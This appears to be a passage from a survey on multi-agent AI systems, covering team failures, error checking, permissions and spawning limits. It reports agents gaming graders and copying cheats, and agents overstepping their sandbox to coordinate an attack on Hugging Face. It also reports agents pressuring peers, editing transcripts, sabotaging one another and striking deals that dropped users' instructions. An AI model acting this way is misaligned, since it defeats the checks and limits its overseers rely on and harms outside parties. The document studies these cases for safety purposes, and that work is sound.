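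*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), published by the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a test of the company's own much larger swarm. The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite in another programming language, working only from its documentation. Planner agents split the work into smaller and smaller pieces, and workers carried them out. After four hours, the new version of the swarm, using the model Grok 4.5, passed 80 percent of a set of tests it had not seen. Cursor had to pause the old version before its second hour because it was getting out of control.

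Cursor also varied the models. Quality was similar whether it used one model throughout or a leading model for planning and a cheap one for the rest, but the costs were very different. The main comparison was between Cursor's own swarms, with the same models and the same amount of time, so it measures progress in the company's product, not how a swarm compares with a single agent. Lin suspects that the swarm helps mainly by keeping each context window short, more than by working in parallel. If so, a single agent that managed its context better might get part of the same benefit, as Kimi's did on BrowseComp when it discarded old results.

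### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of runs by seven agent frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 percent. They sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. The types include repeating finished steps, ignoring what another agent has said, and failing to ask about an unclear request. Single agents make some of these mistakes too, so the failure rates don't show how many failures came from using several agents.

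Later taxonomies cover cases that this one missed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that have different owners and can't see each other's records, as when an orchestrator recruits outside agents. Such a team can fail because no agent discovers that another member has the ability the team needs, a problem with no equivalent in the earlier taxonomy. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies breakdowns in discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Because it leaves out discussions that ended in a correct one, it can't show how often teams recover from the same breakdowns.

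Teams of agents often fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents had favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were scattered among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running on other models only 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with the small Llama model. A debating group scored 18.2 percent, while a single call given all the evidence scored 92.5 percent using about a thirtieth of the tokens.

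Splitting information among agents is therefore a disadvantage of using a team, and it makes sense mainly when no single agent can hold or access all of it. If the orchestrator in the plastics example could fit the methods sections of all 40 papers into one context window, it would probably do better to compare them there than to have ten sub-agents discuss four papers each.

Agents running on the same model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them started work on a game at the same time, 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another Anthropic test, agents with incompatible goals sabotaged one another's work.

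### Chained errors and independent checks

When each step of a job depends on the one before, small error rates compound. Ten steps that each have a 95 percent chance of being right will all be right only about 60 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of ten workers. Splitting the steps among ten agents gives the same odds as having one agent do them all, or worse odds if each handover adds a chance of error.

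A check after each step can improve them a great deal. Suppose the check catches a share c of the errors, the agent then repeats the step once, and the second attempt is as reliable as the first. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the chance with a check is:

p + (1 − p) × c × p

| Share of errors the check catches | Chance that one step is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
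| None | 95.0% | 60% |
| 20% | 96.0% | 66% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 77% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 89% |
| All | 99.8% | 98% |

The table's figures are for a check that never rejects correct work. If the check caught 80 percent of errors but also sent back 10 percent of correct steps, the chance of getting all ten steps right would be 84 percent instead of 89 percent.

Checking early also saves work. If a single check at the end caught 80 percent of failed runs and the agent then retried the whole chain once, the success rate would be 79 percent. The agent would repeat all ten steps in about a third of runs, which averages 3.2 extra steps per run. Checking after every step would reduce that average to 0.4, though the agent would have to run ten checks instead of one.

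In experiments, checking consistently improves results, though it is less clear by how much. Cemri and colleagues report that adding a high-level check raised success by 15.6 percent. Kim and colleagues found that factual errors fell by an average of 22.7 percent in teams where an orchestrator or other agents reviewed the work, and rose by 4.6 percent in independent teams, which had no such review.

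In the same study, Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate how much extra work arises when coordination fails, not how many times more often a team gets a task wrong. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, error amplification did not significantly predict success by itself.

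Later agents in a chain may fail to check the work of earlier ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident probability without verifying that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

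The check therefore has to be independent of the work, and discussion tends to destroy this independence. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, the debating agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five separate answers. Using different models may help only a little. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama with a model from the Qwen family, the models' mistakes became less alike, but the accuracy of a vote rose by only 0.3 points.

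A test against something outside the models is more likely to catch an error the agents share. For the plastics graphs, a program could redraw each curve from the extracted numbers and lay it over the original scan. If an agent had mistaken a logarithmic axis for a linear one, the redrawn curve would visibly differ from the original, even if every agent on the team had agreed with the numbers.

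## When agents build and recruit without being asked

Researchers who compare teams with single agents decide in advance how many agents to use and how they may communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed a team on their own initiative, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

An incident like this shows what agents can do, but without a comparison group, it is weak evidence about how often they do it or why. Experiments can isolate causes, though in simpler settings. Quotations from individual agents are anecdotes that illustrate a line of reasoning, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour.

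### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all of them installed software from the same internal service.

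On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in that service, where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. The agents later found exposed passwords and software flaws that let them reach the internet and outside systems.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed what followed (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board by 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a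 public model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### How the agents shared out the work

Wijk and colleagues classified about 37,000 messages as sharing information or ideas, 19,000 as questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 as coordination.

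A main coordinator emerged about ten hours after the first message. This agent had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects. The new agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments, mostly for a joint effort to cheat the benchmark's scoring. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. Agents often passed on parts of their work, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received an assignment that stemmed from this coordinator. (With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half.)

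The other 90 percent of assignments came from elsewhere, so the group did not depend on a single leader. When the attack on Hugging Face began, different agents took over coordination and divided the participants into "lanes".

Certain experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task, so the coordinator had long-running agents find others with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that its score was already lost and that the result would save "hundreds". In its reasoning, the reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group, and it appears to have gone ahead. Unlike ordinary sub-agents, whose only task comes from their orchestrator, these agents had their own tasks and sacrificed them to help unrelated agents.

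The agents also built tools for working together. One agent set up a mailbox for replies, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others copied it. An agent wrote a log that automatically notified the group when machines restarted. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began digitally signing their messages to prove who had written them.

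The agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner" to manage shared files, with mixed results. When the owner of one file stopped responding and the file disappeared, a teammate looked up how an earlier agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and uploaded a replacement. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier step, and some agents complained that others ignored their holds.

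### The reasons agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons that 100 participating agents gave for joining the attack. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
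| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Many agents wrote about helping their "peers" or "the collective", but this was a recorded reason for joining the attack in only about a fifth of cases. The researchers did not have time to check the labels in the table closely.

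The agents' main reason for the attack was based on a mistake. They had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained a flag as well as whether it was correct. OpenAI's version did not check how they obtained it. Many of the agents already had a flag that would have earned full marks, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this in writing, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In an example OpenAI published, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated that message as permission.

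Some agents refused to take part. Others objected to particular tactics. For example, when one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none actually alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had nobody to tell.

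### What limits the investigation

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read that much themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The participants had also altered parts of some transcripts, though the researchers found only small and obvious changes.

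OpenAI supplied the data and free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The transcripts reveal little about causes because OpenAI selected them largely by searching for agents that had used the message board. They give little idea of what similar agents did if they never found it. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

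### Other incidents

The July message board had a predecessor. According to OpenAI, an agent in training left a note in the same service on 12 May, asking others for a missing file. Staff wiped the messages when they rebuilt the service in early July, without realising their significance, and agents had a new board within days.

In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a separate case from mid-June, in which researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it, but they used the wiki to ask for answers and pool results.

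Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 did something similar during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, using public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off safety filters, and some prompts contained mistakes.

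These cases make it unlikely that the July incident was a fluke of one evaluation. They don't show how often this happens, because the accounts describe the runs in which agents made contact but omit the number of runs in which they didn't.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

In the experiments that follow, researchers gave agents a shared space and tested how they behaved towards one another in it. The experiments did not test whether agents would build such a space themselves.

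Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model were given four hours to convert the same Python program, each into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and recorded whether the conflict ended by force (one agent locked the others out), by passivity (all but one gave up), by truce, or not at all. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98 percent of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In some of these, one agent first won by force and then undid this. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily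 better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions, which left two of the three assignments undone under a deal that no user had approved.

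### Cheating and objections in a mathematics swarm

Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 formal mathematics problems, some of them unsolved. It told the agents to collaborate and not to cheat. They had a public board, private messages and a library that automatically published every accepted proof.

In the run that Clark describes, the agents had solved 37 problems after 57 minutes, when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Its false proofs went into the library, where others studied and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Clark gives the researchers' division of the agents:

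- 9 percent used the flaw without hesitation
- 5 percent refused at first and then cheated
- 24 percent refused and objected
- 62 percent never noticed

Among the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 objected and 14 took part. Objectors warned others, filed bug reports and in some cases stopped work in protest. One tested the flaw and found that it worked, but declined to use it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

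The rules of the exercise partly explain why some agents changed their minds. Each problem went to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the problem to an agent that cheated. When the cheating went unpunished, one agent concluded that the warning against it "now appears to be a bluff".

Agents objected far more often here than in the Hugging Face incident. They ran on a different model, and most had not gone looking for a way to cheat. They also had a feedback channel that they believed reached the organisers. Nobody read it during the run, so their complaints did not stop the cheating.

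### How cheating passes between agents

Testing whether agents cheat because others do requires keeping the model and the task the same and changing only what the agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that did this with 20,111 agents, about 80 percent of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass that test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually marked "accepted" or "rejected".

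| What a GPT-5.6 Luna agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No team | 7% |
| A team record that was still empty | 33% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

The gap between 4 and 94 percent exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. Those figures come from teams whose records filled up as they worked, so a problem that was easy to cheat on could have led to both the first cheat and the later ones. Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Including one accepted cheat instead of none raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent with GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra.

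The starting rate of 44 percent is much higher than the 7 percent for agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

An accepted cheat could influence an agent both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing how to do it. Vaid found evidence of both effects. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, which suggests that agents copied partly because cheating seemed to be allowed. But 68 percent is still high, and an unattributed piece of cheating code raised the cheating rate among single agents from 4 to 12 in 60, which suggests that seeing how to cheat also had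 an effect.

Cheating also spread without any "accepted" labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted one cheat. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

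Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 percent did when it was marked "accepted".

Cheating did not always carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

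Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other versions or settings. In a study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Weighing the explanations

If impossible tasks were the main cause, trouble should cluster around them, as it did in July. In its technical report, OpenAI counted 198 ExploitGym tasks out of 898 that none of its models had solved. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

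Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, however. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents joined the board. In Vaid's experiments, every agent faced a test it could not pass without cheating, but few cheated when they worked alone and weren't given the sentence about acceptance. Scientific American reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

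If training for persistence explains why agents go out of bounds, they should go further the longer they work. OpenAI found that participation in the message board rose with the amount of reasoning an agent could do. It also found that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sometimes earned reward for it. The link with reasoning is suggestive but not conclusive, because an agent that runs longer also has more time to come across the board.

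If teamwork training explains this behavior, agents should look for partners even when nobody has provided any, and accept work from strangers. OpenAI trains its models to delegate through an official collaboration tool. It later found that, in rare cases during training, agents without the tool had used improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this. Teamwork training could also explain why agents readily take assignments and give up their own tasks. A proper test would compare otherwise similar models with and without the training. Anderson suggests checking whether Anthropic trains sub-agents in a similar way, since its agents also coordinated without permission. If Anthropic's agents had no such training, agents may be learning to seek help simply because it works.

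If agents imitate each other, the same model on the same task should behave worse after seeing others behave badly. Vaid tested this with planted records and confirmed it for most of the models. The July incident is weaker evidence of imitation. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion.

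The explanations are compatible because they apply to different stages. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look elsewhere, and persistence keeps it looking. Experience of teamwork makes a stranger's message seem like an offer of help, and seeing other agents follow a plan makes it easier for the agent to join one it would not have started. If this account is right, removing any one of these conditions should make a repeat less likely.

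### How far this applies to ordinary use

The July agents were told to attack software, had far more time to reason than OpenAI's customers can buy, and ran without any of the safeguards on its products. In preliminary experiments on the same benchmark, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall by more than 99 percent when it ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

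Even when each agent is unlikely to break a rule, the chance that at least one will can be high in a large group. If 1,000 agents each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding and sharing a forbidden shortcut, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Others could then copy it, as agents did in the mathematics swarm.

The experiments on cheating and conflict are closer to everyday work than the attack is. Vaid used released models on programming problems, and faulty tests are common in real software. Companies also let several agents edit the same code, sometimes for users who want different things. In such settings, agents are more likely to produce bad work that passes its checks, or to undo one another's changes, than to attack another company.

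Suppose that in the plastics example, one of the 40 scans is too blurred to read, a program accepts only complete tables, and the sub-agents share a folder of finished work. One sub-agent makes up plausible numbers for the blurred graph, and the program marks its table "accepted". The next sub-agent with an unreadable scan now has an example to follow and a reason to think that nobody minds.

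## Limits, permissions and responsibility

The message board in the Hugging Face incident developed in a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. Approving a tool doesn't determine how an agent will use it, and a list of approved tools soon goes out of date once the agent can write its own.

Suppose the plastics researcher's employer approves five tools: the text extractor, the page viewer, the image cropper, the Python sandbox and a tool for starting sub-agents. The graph reader isn't on the list, but the agent can write it in the sandbox. Approving a tool that runs code amounts to approving every program it will run. Tools from outside cause a similar problem, because an MCP server can add tools to its list while the agent is working, and its operator can change what a tool does without changing its name.

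Limits on what an agent may do stay useful longer than a list of tools it may use, because they also cover tools the agent writes later. For example, the employer could let the agent read the folder of papers, write to a results folder and spend up to $20, with no network access unless the researcher agrees. The program around the model has to enforce these limits, because an agent that can edit its tools might also edit a safety check stored among them.

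### Unsafe tools

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether the tools that agents write for harmless tasks cause trouble later. They wrote 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive file and could save a tool for doing so. It then had to unpack another archive, which might contain a file whose stored path pointed outside the chosen folder. A tool that followed that path without checking it could overwrite a system file.

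Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. The rate ranged from 56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge, to 76 percent for GPT-4o. The tool was vulnerable in 34.5 percent of cases. In another 31 percent, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a security check. Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B had the same overall rate, 68 percent, but the tool was vulnerable in 28 percent of cases for Claude and 48 percent for Qwen. Testing each new tool before storing it could therefore prevent only about half of the unsafe cases.

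Another of the researchers' examples shows how reuse can make a tool unsafe. An agent wrote a tool to remove personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. It later used the tool on medical data. The tool worked as designed, but it left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

Shao and colleagues built each of the 25 cases around a known type of vulnerability, so these rates don't measure how often self-made tools are unsafe in ordinary work. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

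Lin, Deng and colleagues survey the risks of agents that keep changing themselves from task to task in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026). They compare a growing tool library to a ratchet because agents readily add abilities and rarely give them up. They say the library becomes more dangerous when an agent adopts a bad tool, loses a safety tool or combines harmless tools in a harmful way.

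An agent may adopt a bad tool because it doesn't notice the harmful part of the code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. Qwen3-235B refused most often, in 7.28 percent of cases, while GPT-4o refused one sample. When the researchers added a short instruction to check each project's safety first, Qwen's refusal rate rose to 69.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.7 to 68.5 percent. Even at a 69 percent refusal rate, an agent that meets two malicious projects has about an even chance of adopting at least one (1 − 0.69² ≈ 0.52). Warned agents might also refuse more safe projects, which this measure would not detect.

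An agent system can lose its safety tools without being attacked. Tools that validate inputs or check permissions take time and sometimes block a task, so a system that keeps the fastest or most successful tools will tend to drop them. Safety tools can also be deleted because they are rarely used. Test-Time Tool Evolution removes rarely used tools when its library grows past 500, so a check for a dangerous kind of file that appears once in a thousand tasks would be among the first removed.

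Lin and colleagues argue for this effect mainly from how selection works. The closest measurement comes from Shao and colleagues, although the system they studied had no safety tool to lose. They let it redesign an agent's workflow to score better on a coding test, and the winning design wrote three answers and combined them in a final step. The agent refused 36.3 percent of requests for harmful code before the redesign and 5.6 percent afterwards. The final step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the more harmful one.

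Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email can be combined to leak data. The plastics agent could leak an unpublished manuscript with just the page viewer and an upload tool. Reviewers can't examine every combination, since a library of 500 tools contains 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. They can instead restrict the flow of information, for example by cutting off network access for any agent that has opened an unpublished paper, but that agent can then no longer ask an outside specialist about anything.

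Stored instructions need checking as well as code, because they can lead an agent to act unsafely in ways that a scan for faulty code would miss. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent that learned from records of its past cases. It behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions jumped by round 60.

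### Checking a library that keeps growing

A sandbox limits the damage a faulty tool can do, even if nobody has found the fault. But its restrictions can rule out some useful tools. ToolMaker, for example, has to download published software, so it couldn't work in a sandbox without network access. A sandbox also doesn't protect a researcher from a tool that reads graphs and returns the wrong numbers.

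Tests can catch some of those errors, though the strict tests in *Tool-Genesis* show how often self-made tools fail on unusual inputs. A sound tool may also be wrong for a new job, so Shao and colleagues propose that a program scan each tool for known flaws before it enters the library, and that a language model judge its safety again when an agent reuses it in a new context. They did not test this proposal.

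Checking a tool every time it is used makes it less economical. If a safety check added 3 cents to each use of the 40-cent graph reader, the saving per use would fall from 8 cents to 5, and the tool would need eight uses to break even instead of five.

A check is useful only if every new tool has to pass it. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent system that updates itself. Hermes had a security scanner, but it blocked only one of the 40 when they came through the route the agent uses to make its own changes. The other 39 left lasting changes in the system.

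A versioned library makes mistakes easier to repair. It keeps each version of a tool, with a record of its author, test results and the tasks that used it. If the researcher finds that version 3 of the graph reader misreads logarithmic axes, the agent can go back to version 2 and redo only the papers that version 3 handled. Someone has to maintain these records. Restoring an old version also can't undo the upload of a manuscript by the new one.

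### Permissions that pass down the chain

A sub-agent may need much less access than the agent that starts it. Suppose the researcher has now agreed to let the plastics orchestrator use an outside digitising service for published papers. The orchestrator then asks a sub-agent to read the graphs in papers 1 to 4.

| Permission | Orchestrator has | Sub-agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | All 40 | Papers 1 to 4 |
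| Writing files | The whole results folder | One table |
| Network access | The digitising service | None |
| Spending | Up to $20 | Up to 50 cents |
| Starting other agents | Yes | No |

If the sub-agent inherits the orchestrator's permissions, it can open 36 papers it has no reason to read and send them to an outside company. Some systems make such inheritance easy. A fork in Claude Code, for example, inherits the original agent's tools and conversation. Lin and colleagues warn that if the initial permissions are too broad, they pass to every later generation of agents and tools.

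The program can narrow access at each handover with a simple rule:

sub-agent's permissions = orchestrator's permissions ∩ subtask's needs

The symbol ∩ means that the sub-agent receives only what is in both sets. If the sub-agent starts another agent, the program applies the rule again, so access can never grow. The orchestrator shouldn't alone decide what a subtask needs, because it might ask for everything to avoid interruptions.

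Spending needs a different rule. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 within a set period. The authorisation is a digital credential that only this agent can use. It expires at the end of the period, and Alice can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. But if the agent recruited four others and gave each the same limit, the four could trade $200,000 in total. To stay within Alice's limit, the agents have to divide the $50,000 or draw on a shared account capped at that amount.

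Information is harder to take back than a spending limit, because revoking a sub-agent's access to the folder doesn't remove a page it has already read or passed on. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that tasks requiring a lot of sensitive background expose more private information, and that tasks needing little context can go to less trusted agents. The plastics orchestrator could therefore send an outside service only a cropped graph from a published paper and keep the unpublished papers in the sandbox.

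Narrow permissions can prevent a sub-agent from finishing its task. If paper 3 describes its method only as "the same as in paper 17", the sub-agent needs a paper it can't open. It could pause and ask for wider access, as sub-agents do in POrchestra. The plastics orchestrator could approve access to paper 17, since it has access to all 40 papers, but if a sub-agent asked for more money than the orchestrator has, the orchestrator would have to refer the request to the researcher. Every such request causes a delay, and a person who receives dozens a day may start approving them without reading them.

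### Stopping runaway growth

When sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own, a small team can quickly become a very large one. If each agent starts b others and this continues for d generations, the total is:

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

If each agent recruits four new agents, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 agents after five generations.

| New agents started by each | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
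|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 4 | 5 | 21 | 85 | 1,365 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 111,111 |

Three quarters of the 1,365 agents belong to the last generation, so lowering the depth limit by one level removes most of them. A depth limit alone would still let one orchestrator start 1,000 agents directly. A cap on the total number prevents that, but the first branch to grow may use up the whole allowance.

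A shared budget limits both the number of generations of sub-agents and the total number of agents. Suppose the first agent has $10, and every agent keeps a fifth of its money and splits the rest equally among four sub-agents. Each sub-agent in the first generation receives $2, each in the second receives 40 cents, and each in the third receives 8 cents. Those in a fourth generation would receive 1.6 cents each, so if the program refuses to start an agent with less than 5 cents, the team stops at 85 agents and can't spend more than the original $10.

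Existing systems limit different things. Kimi caps the number of sub-agents at 300, which a team would reach in the fourth generation if each agent recruited four more. AOrchestra caps attempts and steps, while Anthropic's agent kit leaves it to developers to cap turns and spending. *Reactive Mid-Session Expansion*, by Sáez and Cazila, describes a design that also restricts when agents can be added. A supervising agent can add specialists when it discovers a gap in the team's knowledge, but only in certain phases of a session and only up to a limit. The design also guarantees that the session will end.

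Human attention sets a lower limit than the software does. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For agents, it is the number one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. If checking one agent's report takes two minutes, checking 85 takes almost three hours and checking 1,365 takes more than 45 hours. Other agents could check most of the reports, but a person would then have to decide how far to trust those agents.

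Caps can stop useful work just before it is finished, so agents need to save partial results as they go. Caps also apply only to agents the program starts. They don't cover a person the agent hires, a stranger's agent it meets in a shared workspace, or an outside service that starts its own agents.

### Who answers for a recruited agent

Suppose the plastics researcher allows the agent to get outside help with a difficult graph, as long as the manuscript stays confidential. The agent recruits another company's agent, which passes the page to an image-reading service. The service puts the page on its website as a sample of its work. The confidentiality condition had to be passed on three times to reach the service. If each handover independently had a 90 percent chance of including the condition, the service would receive it only about 73 percent of the time.

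Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish delegating work from dividing it up. Delegating also assigns authority and responsibility, so somebody has to be accountable for the outcome. They worry about what management researchers call the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a worker carries out without examining them. Current models generally comply unless a request clearly breaks a rule. In a long chain, each agent can pass on a slightly distorted request that looks acceptable by itself, and nobody considers the chain as a whole.

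Their remedy is for agents to question requests that are technically allowed but ambiguous in context, or to ask a person to confirm them. The image service's agent, for example, might ask whether it may keep a copy of the page. Sub-agents may not do this readily, because models tend to follow instructions and defer to whoever gives them. Frequent questions would also use up much of the time saved by delegating, which is one reason to reserve the strictest controls for actions that can't be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. They argue that irreversible tasks need "liability firebreaks", which stop responsibility from passing endlessly down the chain.

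An agent also has to consider how well it knows whoever will do the work. It can do the job itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, go to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. Tomašev and colleagues say the choice depends on effort as well as confidence, because negotiating with and monitoring an unfamiliar agent takes work. On very consequential tasks, monitoring an AI agent properly may cost so much that hiring a person is cheaper.

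Identity systems can at least show whose agent did what. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. If Alice owns a trading agent, she remains accountable for it after its right to trade expires. To trace responsibility along a chain of agents, each recruited agent needs an owner and a credential of its own. Otherwise the record stops at the first agent without them.

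Naming an agent's owner doesn't settle how to divide the blame for a loss. Alice's agent could lose $49,000 on a foolish trade while staying within its limit. Alice authorised the agent, but a developer built it and another company trained its model. Holding Alice responsible would encourage owners to set limits carefully, though Alice may have had no way to detect a fault in the model. Developers would have more reason to make safer products if they were held responsible, but they can't control how much money each customer puts at risk.

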